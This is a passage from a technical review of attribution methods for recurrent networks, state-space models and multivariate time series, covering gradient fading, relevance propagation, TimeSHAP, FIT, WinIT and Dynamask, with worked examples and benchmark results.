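*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended the results for interventional values to models called tensor trains. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor train stores a large tensor as a chain of small ones, much as a weighted automaton stores the outputs for all sequences as a chain of matrices. The data distribution can also be a tensor train, a class that includes every HMM over a finite set of symbols.

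The October 2025 paper shows that, with enough processors working in parallel, the time to compute exact scores grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. This is possible because matrix products can be grouped in any way. One processor can multiply the first two matrices while another multiplies the next two, so the length of the chain halves in each round. The chain structure is essential, because the same problem is #P-hard for tensors connected in arbitrary ways.

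The result covers linear RNNs, which update their state without an activation function such as the sigmoid. In the second-order version, the symbol and the previous state can also multiply each other. For any given symbol $x_t$, the update is

$$h_t=A_{x_t}h_{t-1}+c_{x_t}$$

with a matrix $A_{x_t}$ and a vector $c_{x_t}$ that depend only on the symbol. Adding a constant 1 to the state vector absorbs $c_{x_t}$ into the matrix, which makes each output of the network a weighted automaton. The October result therefore mainly makes the calculation faster and extends it to more kinds of data.

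The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary RNNs and LSTMs, because their activation functions and gates generally prevent them from being written as one fixed matrix per symbol. The paper does cover some nonlinear networks, namely feed-forward ones whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact scores for these are hard to compute even with one hidden layer, but can be computed in polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer stays below a fixed limit. The polynomial's degree grows with that limit, so the method suits only very narrow networks.

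## Tracing credit back through a recurrent network

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most trained RNNs and LSTMs. A faster approach follows the network's calculation backward, from the output through each hidden state to the inputs. This usually takes one forward and one backward pass, but credit can shrink or be misassigned at every step.

### Why gradients fade

Because an early reading reaches the output only through later hidden states, the chain rule makes the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to the reading at step $t$ a product with one factor for each later step:

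$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

When the state is a vector, each factor is a matrix, but the problem also appears when the state is a single number. If every state-to-state derivative is 0.9, the product over 50 steps is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. With derivatives of 1.1, it is about 117.

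A tiny gradient can mean that the network's state no longer contains information about the reading, in which case a low score is correct. It can also mean that the reading still determines the output, but the state has saturated, so a small change to the reading barely changes the output.

Two small networks illustrate these cases. The first computes $h_t=0.9h_{t-1}+x_t$. A reading of 1 adds only 0.005 to the state 50 steps later. Replacing the reading with 0 removes that 0.005, so the gradient and occlusion both show that the reading has almost no remaining effect.

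The second network works like a latch for pump alarms, with $x_t=1$ for an alarm and 0 for silence:

$$h_t=\sigma(10h_{t-1}+10x_t-5),\qquad h_0=0$$

An alarm in the first hour moves the state to 0.993, where it stays through nine silent hours. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so each state-to-state derivative is only about 0.07. The gradient of the final state with respect to the alarm is about $3\times10^{-12}$. Yet replacing the alarm with silence lowers the final state from 0.993 to 0.007.

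Occlusion separates the two cases here. If there were a second alarm, occlusion would have to remove both alarms together, because either one alone sets the latch.

Integrated gradients also solve the problem if the integral is computed exactly. With silence as the baseline, the correct score for the single alarm is 0.986. Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at a limited number of points, which is unreliable here because the latch's output changes almost entirely within a very narrow range around $x_1=0.5$. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points includes 0.5 and gives a score of about 191, while a sum over 49 points misses the range and gives almost zero.

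This may also happen in trained networks. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) joined sentences from different newsgroup posts and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a post on the predicted topic. For an LSTM, it did in 59% of cases with gradient times input and in 60% with integrated gradients using 50 points. They had expected a larger improvement and suggest the calculation may need smaller intervals. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output would reveal errors caused by intervals that are too large.

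### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

The LSTM's gates reduce fading during training, but they don't always prevent it in explanations. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied saliency, the absolute value of the gradient. They argue that once the terms containing weight matrices have faded, the state-to-state derivative of an LSTM is approximately

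$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\approx o_t\odot\bigl(1-\tanh^2(s_t)\bigr)\odot f_t$$

where $o_t$ and $f_t$ are the output and forget gates and $s_t$ is the internal state. Multiplying this expression over many steps overstates the fading. The LSTM passes $s_t$ directly to the next step, so on that path the output gate and the tanh term apply only once, at the end. The rest of the product consists of forget gates. With forget gates of 0.99, about 61% of the gradient survives 50 steps, compared with 0.5% at 0.9.

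For their synthetic test, Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 variables and 100 time steps. In a box covering some variables and time steps, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then measured how well the saliency map overlapped with the sample's values, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Position of the box | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
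|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM's accuracy helps distinguish the two causes of a low score. With the early box, the LSTM did little better than chance, so it had not learned to use the box, and a map that ignores the box is correct. With the middle box, it classified almost every series correctly, but its map highlighted only the last few steps, which contained nothing but noise, so the explanation failed. The LSTM was also close to chance on three further datasets, with boxes in varying positions or several smaller boxes, so its poor maps there provide little evidence about saliency.

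Ismail and colleagues also used functional MRI recordings of activity in 360 brain regions. Their LSTM used 38 time steps of activity followed by 10 steps of rest to classify whether a person was gambling or doing a memory task. Models trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient entries (the top 10%) came from that period.

Removing those entries lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the entries that a modified network's map ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The original LSTM therefore used earlier entries that its own saliency map ranked too low.

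The modified network uses input-cell attention. Instead of the current input $x_t$, the LSTM cell receives several weighted averages of all inputs so far:

$$M_t=A_tX_t,\qquad A_t=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\bigr)$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. Each row of $A_t$ is a set of weights that add up to 1. Every input has a direct path to the final step, so its gradient no longer has to pass through all the states in between. When Ismail and colleagues added the mechanism only to the last 10 steps, saliency reached further back but still faded.

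Input-cell attention makes a network easier to explain by changing how it is built, so an engineer with a trained pump model would have to train a new one, which could rely on different readings. The new model can also be less accurate than other designs. When the box's position varied from sample to sample, a network with input-cell attention classified 77.6% of the series correctly, while an LSTM with ordinary self-attention reached 100%. Temporal saliency rescaling, a later method, adjusts the scores without changing the model.

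Saliency from a recurrent network can still indicate which variables matter. *Learning brain dynamics for decoding and predicting individual differences* (Misra, Surampudi and colleagues, 2021) trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to identify which of 15 film clips a person was watching. Removing the brain regions with the highest average saliency reduced accuracy more than removing random regions from the same brain network. However, the saliency was averaged over time, so the test doesn't show whether the scores correctly identified when a region mattered.

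### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output's value among the quantities that produced it, rather than measuring how the output would respond to a small change. It repeats this division layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes how to apply LRP to the operations in an LSTM.

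The starting relevance is the output score for the chosen class. In a linear layer, where $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the relevance and the gate gets none.

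The internal state, $s_t=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot u_t$, is a sum of old and new content, so the method again divides relevance between them in proportion to their contributions. If the old content contributes 1.0, the new content contributes 0.4, and the state has a relevance of 0.7, then the old content gets 0.5 and the new content gets 0.2.

Repeating this division shows how relevance fades. If the new content at each step depends only on the current input, the share of the final state's relevance that goes back to step $t$ is

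$$\frac{i_t\,u_t\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}f_k}{s_T}$$

With forget gates of 0.9, old content again loses nearly all its weight after 50 steps. Here the small share accurately reflects how little of that content remains in the state. The formula contains no derivatives, so a flat activation function doesn't reduce the share further.

Arras and colleagues justify the gate rule by arguing that a gate's purpose is to control the flow of information rather than to carry it. They also justify it mathematically, using a linear approximation of the product of gate and signal around the nearest point where that product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. The approximation therefore assigns the whole product to the signal.

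The usual gate rule misses inputs that matter because they open a gate. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the reward in a simple game, where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network learned to use the moneybag to open the input gate for coins. The usual rule assigned no relevance to picking up the moneybag, but two rules that give the gate a share of the relevance did.

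Another weakness is that the constant offsets $b_j$ also receive relevance, which never reaches an input. In the latch network, the linear rule gives the single alarm a score of more than 1,000, although the output is 0.993. The offsets receive a negative score of almost the same size, so the total is correct but the size of the alarm's score is not meaningful. Methods such as DeepLIFT avoid this by explaining how the output differs from its value at a baseline, because the constant offsets cancel in that difference.

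Despite these problems, LRP often does well on trained networks. Poerner and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then checked whether each method gave the highest score to the verb's subject. For an LSTM's correct predictions, LRP and one-word occlusion both found the subject in 86% of cases, integrated gradients in 78%, and gradient times input in 73%. Always choosing the word just before the verb found it in 66%, so many of the sentences didn't require tracing credit back more than one word.

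### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition measures the contribution of a whole phrase. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, run the LSTM forward while splitting both of its states into two parts:

$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t,\qquad s_t=\beta^s_t+\gamma^s_t$$

The $\beta$ terms come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ terms involve at least one other part of the input. All four start at zero.

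Gates make the two parts hard to separate because they combine them. The input to a gate's activation function is a sum of terms from the current word, the phrase so far, the other words so far and a constant offset. The method divides the gate's value among these terms as a Shapley value does, by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. This is fast because there are at most four terms.

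Call the resulting parts of the forget gate $L_x$, $L_\beta$, $L_\gamma$ and $L_b$. When the current word belongs to the phrase, multiplying the gate by the old internal state gives

$$f_t\odot s_{t-1}=(L_x+L_\beta+L_b)\odot\beta^s_{t-1}+\bigl[L_\gamma\odot\beta^s_{t-1}+f_t\odot\gamma^s_{t-1}\bigr]$$

The first product goes into the phrase's part and the bracket into the rest. The method splits the new content similarly and repeats this at every step. At the end, the output weights multiplied by $\beta_T$ give the phrase's score. The interaction in "not bad" is the score of the phrase minus the separate scores of "not" and "bad".

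In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The gradient, integrated gradients, leaving out one word and an older decomposition method all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer reviews containing a passage of the opposite sentiment. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive passages as negative, while contextual decomposition separated positive from negative passages much better.

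These results don't prove that the other methods describe the LSTM wrongly. Contextual decomposition assigns a phrase's interactions with other words to the rest of the sentence, so it shows roughly what the phrase contributes by itself. Leaving out a word shows its effect in context, and "favorite" may well make "used to be my favorite" more negative. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) add that some of the comparison scores came from a linear model that ignores word order, so they are a poor standard for a model that uses it.

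### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues designed a test with a known correct answer. An LSTM with a single memory cell and only 17 parameters reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked by being placed in a second row of the input. One version must add the two marked numbers, $n_a+n_b$, and the other must subtract the later from the earlier, $n_a-n_b$. A good explanation should give all the credit to these two numbers, in proportion to their values and with a minus sign for the second number in subtraction.

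They trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of up to 10 steps, then tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. All the networks solved their task almost perfectly, so poor network performance can't account for a wrong explanation. The table shows the average correlation between each number and its score, and the share of the total absolute score assigned to the two numbers.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Addition: share | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Subtraction: share |
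|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.9% | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| LRP, all to signal | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.9% | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half to gate | 0.290 | 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
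| LRP, proportional | 0.008 | 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

Subtraction is a harder test than addition because the network has to track which marked number came first. Addition only requires summing one row of the input, in any order, while subtraction requires the gates to treat the second number differently because of earlier inputs.

Arras and colleagues think occlusion failed because every training sequence contained two marked numbers. Setting one to zero produces an input unlike any in training, and the network may then treat the remaining number as the first. Occlusion is a limited check for forgotten readings for the same reason, since the output may change a lot because the altered series is impossible. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because saturated gates make it divide a gate's value inaccurately among the gate's inputs.

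Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, which suits gradient times input, and the sequences are too short to test fading over many steps. In their book chapter, Arras and colleagues report that LRP's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, possibly because the gates then store some of the numbers. If so, a rule that gives gates no credit would miss part of the calculation.

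They also removed up to three words from film reviews, starting with the words each method scored highest, and measured the loss in accuracy. On a scale where removing words at random scores 0 and removing them in occlusion's order scores 100, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition can therefore find influential words even though it failed on subtraction.

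### Attention weights

Some recurrent networks include an attention layer, which computes a weight for each time step and uses these weights to average the hidden states. The weights are appealing as an explanation because the network uses them and they require no extra computation.

Critics point out that a weight shows how much the network uses a hidden state, not how much it uses the input at that step. In an RNN, a hidden state also contains information from earlier inputs, so a large weight on hour six could reflect a reading from hour three. Murdoch and colleagues object that the weights don't show which class an input supports. Arras and colleagues add that the weights don't account for the network's other layers.

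Recent results suggest that attention weights contain some information but are unreliable. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested explanations of transformers, which are built around attention, on a faithfulness scale where values near −1 are best. Tracing the attention weights scored −0.944 for one combination of model and dataset but +0.930 for another, where it was misleading. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in every setting for two of the models. An attention map therefore needs the same checks as any other attribution.

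### Mamba and other state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are newer recurrent networks that process long sequences efficiently. Their core update is

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

This resembles a linear RNN, but in Mamba the coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. The input can therefore affect what the model keeps, much as it does through the gates of an LSTM.

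Gradients are still an unreliable way to score inputs. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods in 13 combinations of model and dataset by altering inputs in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the output. Gradient times input did worse than a random ranking in nine combinations. The paper's own method, a version of relevance propagation also called MambaLRP, did best in all 13.

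Gradient times input fails to preserve the total relevance in three places in Mamba. The first is an activation function that multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. The second is the recurrence, because its coefficients depend on the input. The third is a gate that multiplies two signals computed from the same input, which makes gradient times input count the result twice. For example, the function $x^2$ has a gradient of $2x$, so gradient times input gives $2x^2$, twice the function's value.

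MambaLRP treats the sigmoid and the coefficients as constants and halves the relevance at the gate. Treating the coefficients as constants mattered most. Without it, the faithfulness score for image classification fell from 4.715 to 0.144.

With fixed coefficients, the update is linear, so relevance can pass through it without difficulty, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use this to explain video classifiers in a single forward pass. They write the final state exactly as a sum of contributions, where the contribution from step $t$ is

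$$q_t=\Bigl(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}A_k\Bigr)B_tx_t$$

Old inputs can therefore fade in Mamba too, at a rate that depends on the inputs that follow, but they don't have to fade completely. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined a Mamba language model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). The most relevant tokens were often among the last few, but others came from across the whole text.

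The order in which a model reads its input also affects which parts fade from its state. One half of the video model reads the frames backward, so the first frame is read last and has the least time to fade. Trędowicz and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much a frame at that position could affect the final state. This makes frames easier to compare, but it can raise the score of a frame that has little effect on the final state.

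The method decomposes the state inside each block of the network exactly, but only approximates the effect on the final output. A low score can also mean that contributions from different blocks cancel, so the method measures how far the blocks agree and reduces the scores where they disagree.

Fixing the coefficients causes the same problem as giving no credit to gates. Suppose an alarm adds 0.8 to the state, and a reset signal then erases that contribution by setting $A_t$ to 0. With fixed coefficients, the alarm and the reset both score zero, even though the output is low because of the reset.

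Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the coefficients a share of the credit. They compare the input with a baseline and divide the change in a product $ab$ between its factors:

$$R_a=b^0\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b,\qquad R_b=a^0\Delta b+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

Here $a^0$ and $b^0$ are the baseline values, and $\Delta$ is the difference from them. If the baseline has no alarm and no reset, $A_t$ changes from 1 to 0 and the old state from 0 to 0.8. The alarm then scores 0.4 and the reset −0.4. These scores show that the two signals cancelled each other, but they don't predict the effect of removing one. Without the reset, the state would be 0.8, not 0.4.

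Kakati and Puhan found the same limitation in image classifiers. Their scores added up to the difference in output almost exactly, but the scores weren't estimates of the effects of changing parts of the model. MambaLIFT was more faithful than MambaLRP on both classifiers in tests that replaced pixels with the image's mean colour, but it had no clear advantage when the tests used blurred pixels.

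## Scoring time steps, windows and groups of inputs

When a model reads several sensors, an entry's score has to identify both the right time and the right variable, but popular attribution methods often find only the time. Scoring larger units, such as a whole time step or a stretch of one sensor's readings, avoids some of these errors, but the result then depends on the choice of unit.

### The right time step but the wrong variable

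*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods on 70 synthetic datasets, which combined seven kinds of random background, from plain noise to autoregressive series, with ten layouts of informative entries. Each series was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In one layout, the informative entries formed a large box in the middle of the grid. In others, the box was small or moved between samples, or only a few variables or time steps carried the signal. The signal was usually a constant, added for one class and subtracted for the other.

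They trained an LSTM, the LSTM with input-cell attention from their 2019 paper, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies small filters along the time axis. They computed attribution maps with ten methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%, so poor maps can't be due simply to networks failing to learn the task.

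One test of a map replaced its highest-scoring entries with fresh draws from the background process and recorded the drop in accuracy. Two other measures were precision, the share of the selected score on informative entries, and recall, the share of the informative region that the selection covered.

Most combinations of network and method failed to reliably identify the informative entries. The maps often highlighted the correct time steps but gave high scores to nearly all variables at those steps, so recall over variables was high but precision was very low. A pump operator using such a map would know that something important happened in the third hour, but not whether it involved temperature or pressure.

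The scores were especially poor for the LSTM. With every method, removing entries in order of their scores lowered its accuracy about as fast as removing them at random. In general, precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method.

Apart from the class signal, the variables in these datasets are independent, so unrealistic combinations of variables are unlikely to be the main cause. The maps were much clearer for a convolutional network given the whole grid as an image, and for a TCN given the grid as one long single-variable series. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when the input has separate time and variable dimensions, but they do not give a mathematical reason.

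### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any existing attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. This gives the step's time score. Repeat for every step.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives each variable's score at that step.
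4. Multiply the two scores.

With $R_{j,s}(x)$ for the original method's score of variable $j$ at step $s$, and $x^{-t}$ for the series with step $t$ set to zero, the time score and the final score are

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{j,s}\bigl|R_{j,s}(x)-R_{j,s}(x^{-t})\bigr|,\qquad \text{score}_{i,t}=\Delta_t\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

where $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the same sum after setting only variable $i$ at step $t$ to zero.

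For a TCN on the moving-box data, rescaling raised the plain gradient's area under the precision curve from 0.229 to 0.326 and its area under the recall curve from 0.394 to 0.456. With the box fixed in the middle, the areas rose less, from 0.328 to 0.381 for precision and from 0.457 to 0.471 for recall. Example maps for the other networks also looked better, except with methods that add noise to the input, such as SmoothGrad.

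With 50 variables and 50 time steps, checking every variable at every step takes 2,550 extra maps. Checking variables at only the top tenth of steps takes 300. Computing one score per time step and one per variable over the whole series, then multiplying them, takes 100.

The version that needs less computation can give high scores to inputs that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses temperature only in hour three and pressure only in hour five. Both hours and both variables get high scores, so multiplying them gives high scores to all four combinations, including temperature in hour five and pressure in hour three.

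Both versions still put zeros into the series regardless of the neighbouring values. They also test each step alone, so they can miss a run of high readings if removing any one of them barely changes the model's output while the others remain.

### Scoring events and merging old history

TimeSHAP handles such runs better because it removes time steps in groups. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) developed it for models that detect bank fraud from a customer's past events, such as logins and payments. They object that the usual way of applying KernelSHAP to a recurrent network changes only the latest event and leaves the hidden state as it was, so earlier events can't receive any credit.

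TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence instead. It can treat either the time steps or the variables as the players in the Shapley formula. With $\bar x_i$ for the training average of variable $i$, the altered entries are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{scoring time steps:}\quad & \tilde x_{i,t}=z_t\,x_{i,t}+(1-z_t)\,\bar x_i\\
\text{scoring variables:}\quad & \tilde x_{i,t}=z_i\,x_{i,t}+(1-z_i)\,\bar x_i
\end{aligned}$$

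where each switch $z$ is 1 if TimeSHAP keeps the step or variable and 0 if it removes it. KernelSHAP then estimates the Shapley values from the model's outputs.

Long histories still contain too many steps to score separately, so TimeSHAP merges the oldest ones into a single unit. To decide which steps to merge, it splits the sequence into an old block and a recent block, and computes exact Shapley values for the two blocks from four model outputs. The recent block starts with only the latest event, and TimeSHAP moves the split back one event at a time until the old block's score is below a tolerance.

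In 1,000 sequences that the model flagged as fraud, a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median number of units from 138.5 to 14. The share of sequences short enough for exact calculation rose from 10% to 58.3%. For repeated estimates of the same score, the ratio of standard deviation to mean fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so the variation was still about as large as the scores themselves.

Merging can also hide important events. If one old event greatly raises the fraud score and another lowers it by the same amount, their block gets a score of zero and TimeSHAP merges them.

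To score single entries, TimeSHAP first finds the important time steps and variables. It then scores each entry where an important time step and an important variable cross, and groups the remaining entries. With two important steps and three important variables, this leaves 13 units to score, even if the grid has 600 entries.

Bento and colleagues trained the fraud model, a gated recurrent unit network, on data with about 20 million events. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. One sequence of 286 events had a fraud score of 0.84. In that sequence, a change to the account settings four events before the latest one had an importance score of 0.48. The login after it scored 0.049, the next two payments 0.089 and 0.24, and the latest payment only 0.001.

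Fraud analysts recognised a settings change, a login and a payment as a pattern typical of stolen accounts. Bento and colleagues explain the payment's low score by saying that the earlier events already gave the model enough information. Redundancy alone may not explain it, because a Shapley value also includes the payment's effect when the earlier events are missing. The payment may have added little evidence in any context, or its effects may have cancelled out across these contexts.

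The customer's age also had a high average score, and a later audit found more false alarms for older customers. The explanation pointed to a possible problem, but the audit provided the evidence of unequal treatment. The analysts' agreement shows that the explanations were plausible, but it doesn't establish that they were faithful.

TimeSHAP doesn't score each step in isolation, and when it removes a step, it removes all of that step's variables together. But it replaces them with training averages, ignoring the neighbouring events, and it still explains the output as a sum of separate effects.

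### Measuring how an observation shifts the prediction

FIT (Feature Importance in Time), introduced in *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni et al., 2020), addresses the problem of unrealistic replacements. It is designed for models that update a prediction, such as a hospital patient's risk of death, at every time step. FIT scores a new observation by how much of the latest change in the prediction that observation explains.

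FIT measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and increases as they differ. For a set of variables $S$ at step $t$, the score is

$$\begin{aligned}I(S,t)={}&\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid x_{1:t-1})\bigr)\\&-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid x_{1:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr)\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the total shift caused by all the new observations. The second is the shift that remains unexplained when only the observations in $S$ are known.

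To calculate the second term, FIT needs values at step $t$ for the variables outside $S$. It trains a recurrent generator to predict the next observations from past ones, including how variables vary together. FIT then draws the values from this generator, given the past and the observations in $S$, and averages the model's outputs over these draws.

Suppose the pump has both a temperature and a pressure sensor, and the third hour's readings raise the probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.9. The new temperature alone would raise it to 0.8, and the new pressure alone to 0.3. Using natural logarithms, FIT measures the total shift as 1.15 and scores temperature at 1.11 and pressure at 0.35. These scores add up to 1.46, which is more than the total shift, so FIT is not additive. It can score both sensors as a group, but the user has to choose the group.

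In their "State" test, Tonekaboni and colleagues generated data from a two-state HMM with three variables. The label depended on one variable in the first state and a different one in the second. They counted an entry as important only if it belonged to the relevant variable when the state changed. FIT scored best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.798 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Integrated gradients came second with 0.565.

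FIT's results on hospital data were mixed. For a model that predicted death within 48 hours, removing the 50 observations per patient that FIT scored highest lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. For a model that predicted treatments, the drop was 0.050 with FIT and 0.072 with GradSHAP, which combines gradients with Shapley values.

FIT accounts for dependence in the data to the extent that its generator is accurate. However, it scores each observation or chosen group separately, and only for its immediate effect. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that a generator covering several time steps could extend FIT to delayed effects.

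### Crediting delayed effects

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) makes this extension. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, start with the effect of removing a variable over an interval. Let $i_S(a,b)$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when WinIT removes the variables in $S$ from step $a$ to step $b$. The credit for the observation at step $a$ is the difference between two such effects:

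$$I(S,a,b)=i_S(a,b)-i_S(a+1,b)$$

If $a=b$, the credit is just $i_S(b,b)$. WinIT then averages these credits over the predictions in a window that starts at $a$.

For the pump readings 40, 41, 55, 56, 57 and 57 °C, suppose the final probability of a blockage is 0.95. If WinIT removes the readings from hour three onward, its generator sees only 40 and 41 and continues with similar values, so the probability might fall by 0.90. If it removes the readings from hour four onward, the generator has already seen the jump to 55 and continues with high values, so the probability might fall by only 0.04. The third reading gets a credit of 0.86. (WinIT adds up the changes for both classes, which would double these numbers.)

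Unlike occlusion, WinIT gives most of the credit to the first high reading, which helps show when a problem began. The later readings get less credit but still contain evidence, since they would matter if the first were missing.

Leung and colleagues compared methods on a "Spike" dataset, where the label changes as soon as one variable spikes, and on a delayed version, where it changes two steps after the spike. They also repeated the State test. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Augmented occlusion replaces a value with other values of the same variable from the data.

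| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

FIT failed on the delayed data because the spike does not change the prediction when it occurs. WinIT found the spike only if the window was long enough. With a delay of two steps, performance rose until the window covered three steps and then levelled off. An engineer who doesn't know how long a fault takes to affect the prediction should therefore try several window lengths.

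On the hospital mortality task, removing the 50 highest-scoring observations per patient lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with Dynamask and 0.073 with FIT. This test also overwrote all later values of the same variable, which favours methods that select early observations. WinIT still outperformed the other two methods under two other removal rules.

WinIT's generator uses only observations from before the removed interval. The values it fills in therefore reflect how a sensor's readings develop over time, but not what the other sensors show during the interval. If it fills in normal temperatures while the pressure readings still indicate a blockage, the combination may be impossible. Like FIT, WinIT normally scores one variable at a time, so it can miss two sensors that can substitute for each other. In the July 2026 tests, both methods also gave a score of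 zero to an earlier reading that the model used.

### Learning a mask from neighbouring values

Dynamask looks for a small set of entries that together preserve the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give every entry a mask value $m_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the entry, and lower values move it toward an average of the same variable at nearby times. In one version, this is

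$$\tilde x_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}+(1-m_{i,t})\,\mu_{i,t}$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the average of variable $i$ over a few steps on either side of $t$, including $t$ itself.

Dynamask then adjusts all the mask values together by gradient descent to minimise

$$L_{\text{error}}(m)+\lambda_a\,\bigl\|\mathrm{sort}(m)-r_a\bigr\|^2+\lambda_c\sum_{i,t}\bigl|m_{i,t+1}-m_{i,t}\bigr|$$

The first term penalises changes in the prediction. In the second, $r_a$ is a list of zeros and ones, with a fraction $a$ of ones, so this term pushes the mask towards keeping that fraction of entries and dropping the rest. The optional third term penalises rapid changes in the mask over time. The user can look for the smallest $a$ that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

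With one neighbour on each side, the replacement for the pump's fourth reading is the average of 55, 56 and 57. This is still 56, so dropping the reading changes nothing. The replacement for the third is the average of 41, 55 and 56, or about 50.7, so dropping it blurs the jump from 41 to 55.

This also means Dynamask can't remove a steady level. If a pressure sensor reads 3 bar throughout, every average is also 3, so masking doesn't change the series. The mask will tend to mark all these readings as unimportant, even if the model would give a completely different output at 5 bar.

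Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a known function that used only some of the entries in a grid of 50 variables and 50 time steps. All methods had nearly perfect precision. When the function used only a few variables, the area under the recall curve was 0.58 for Dynamask and at most 0.16 for the others. When the function used only a few time steps, the area was 0.68 for Dynamask and again at most 0.16 for the others.

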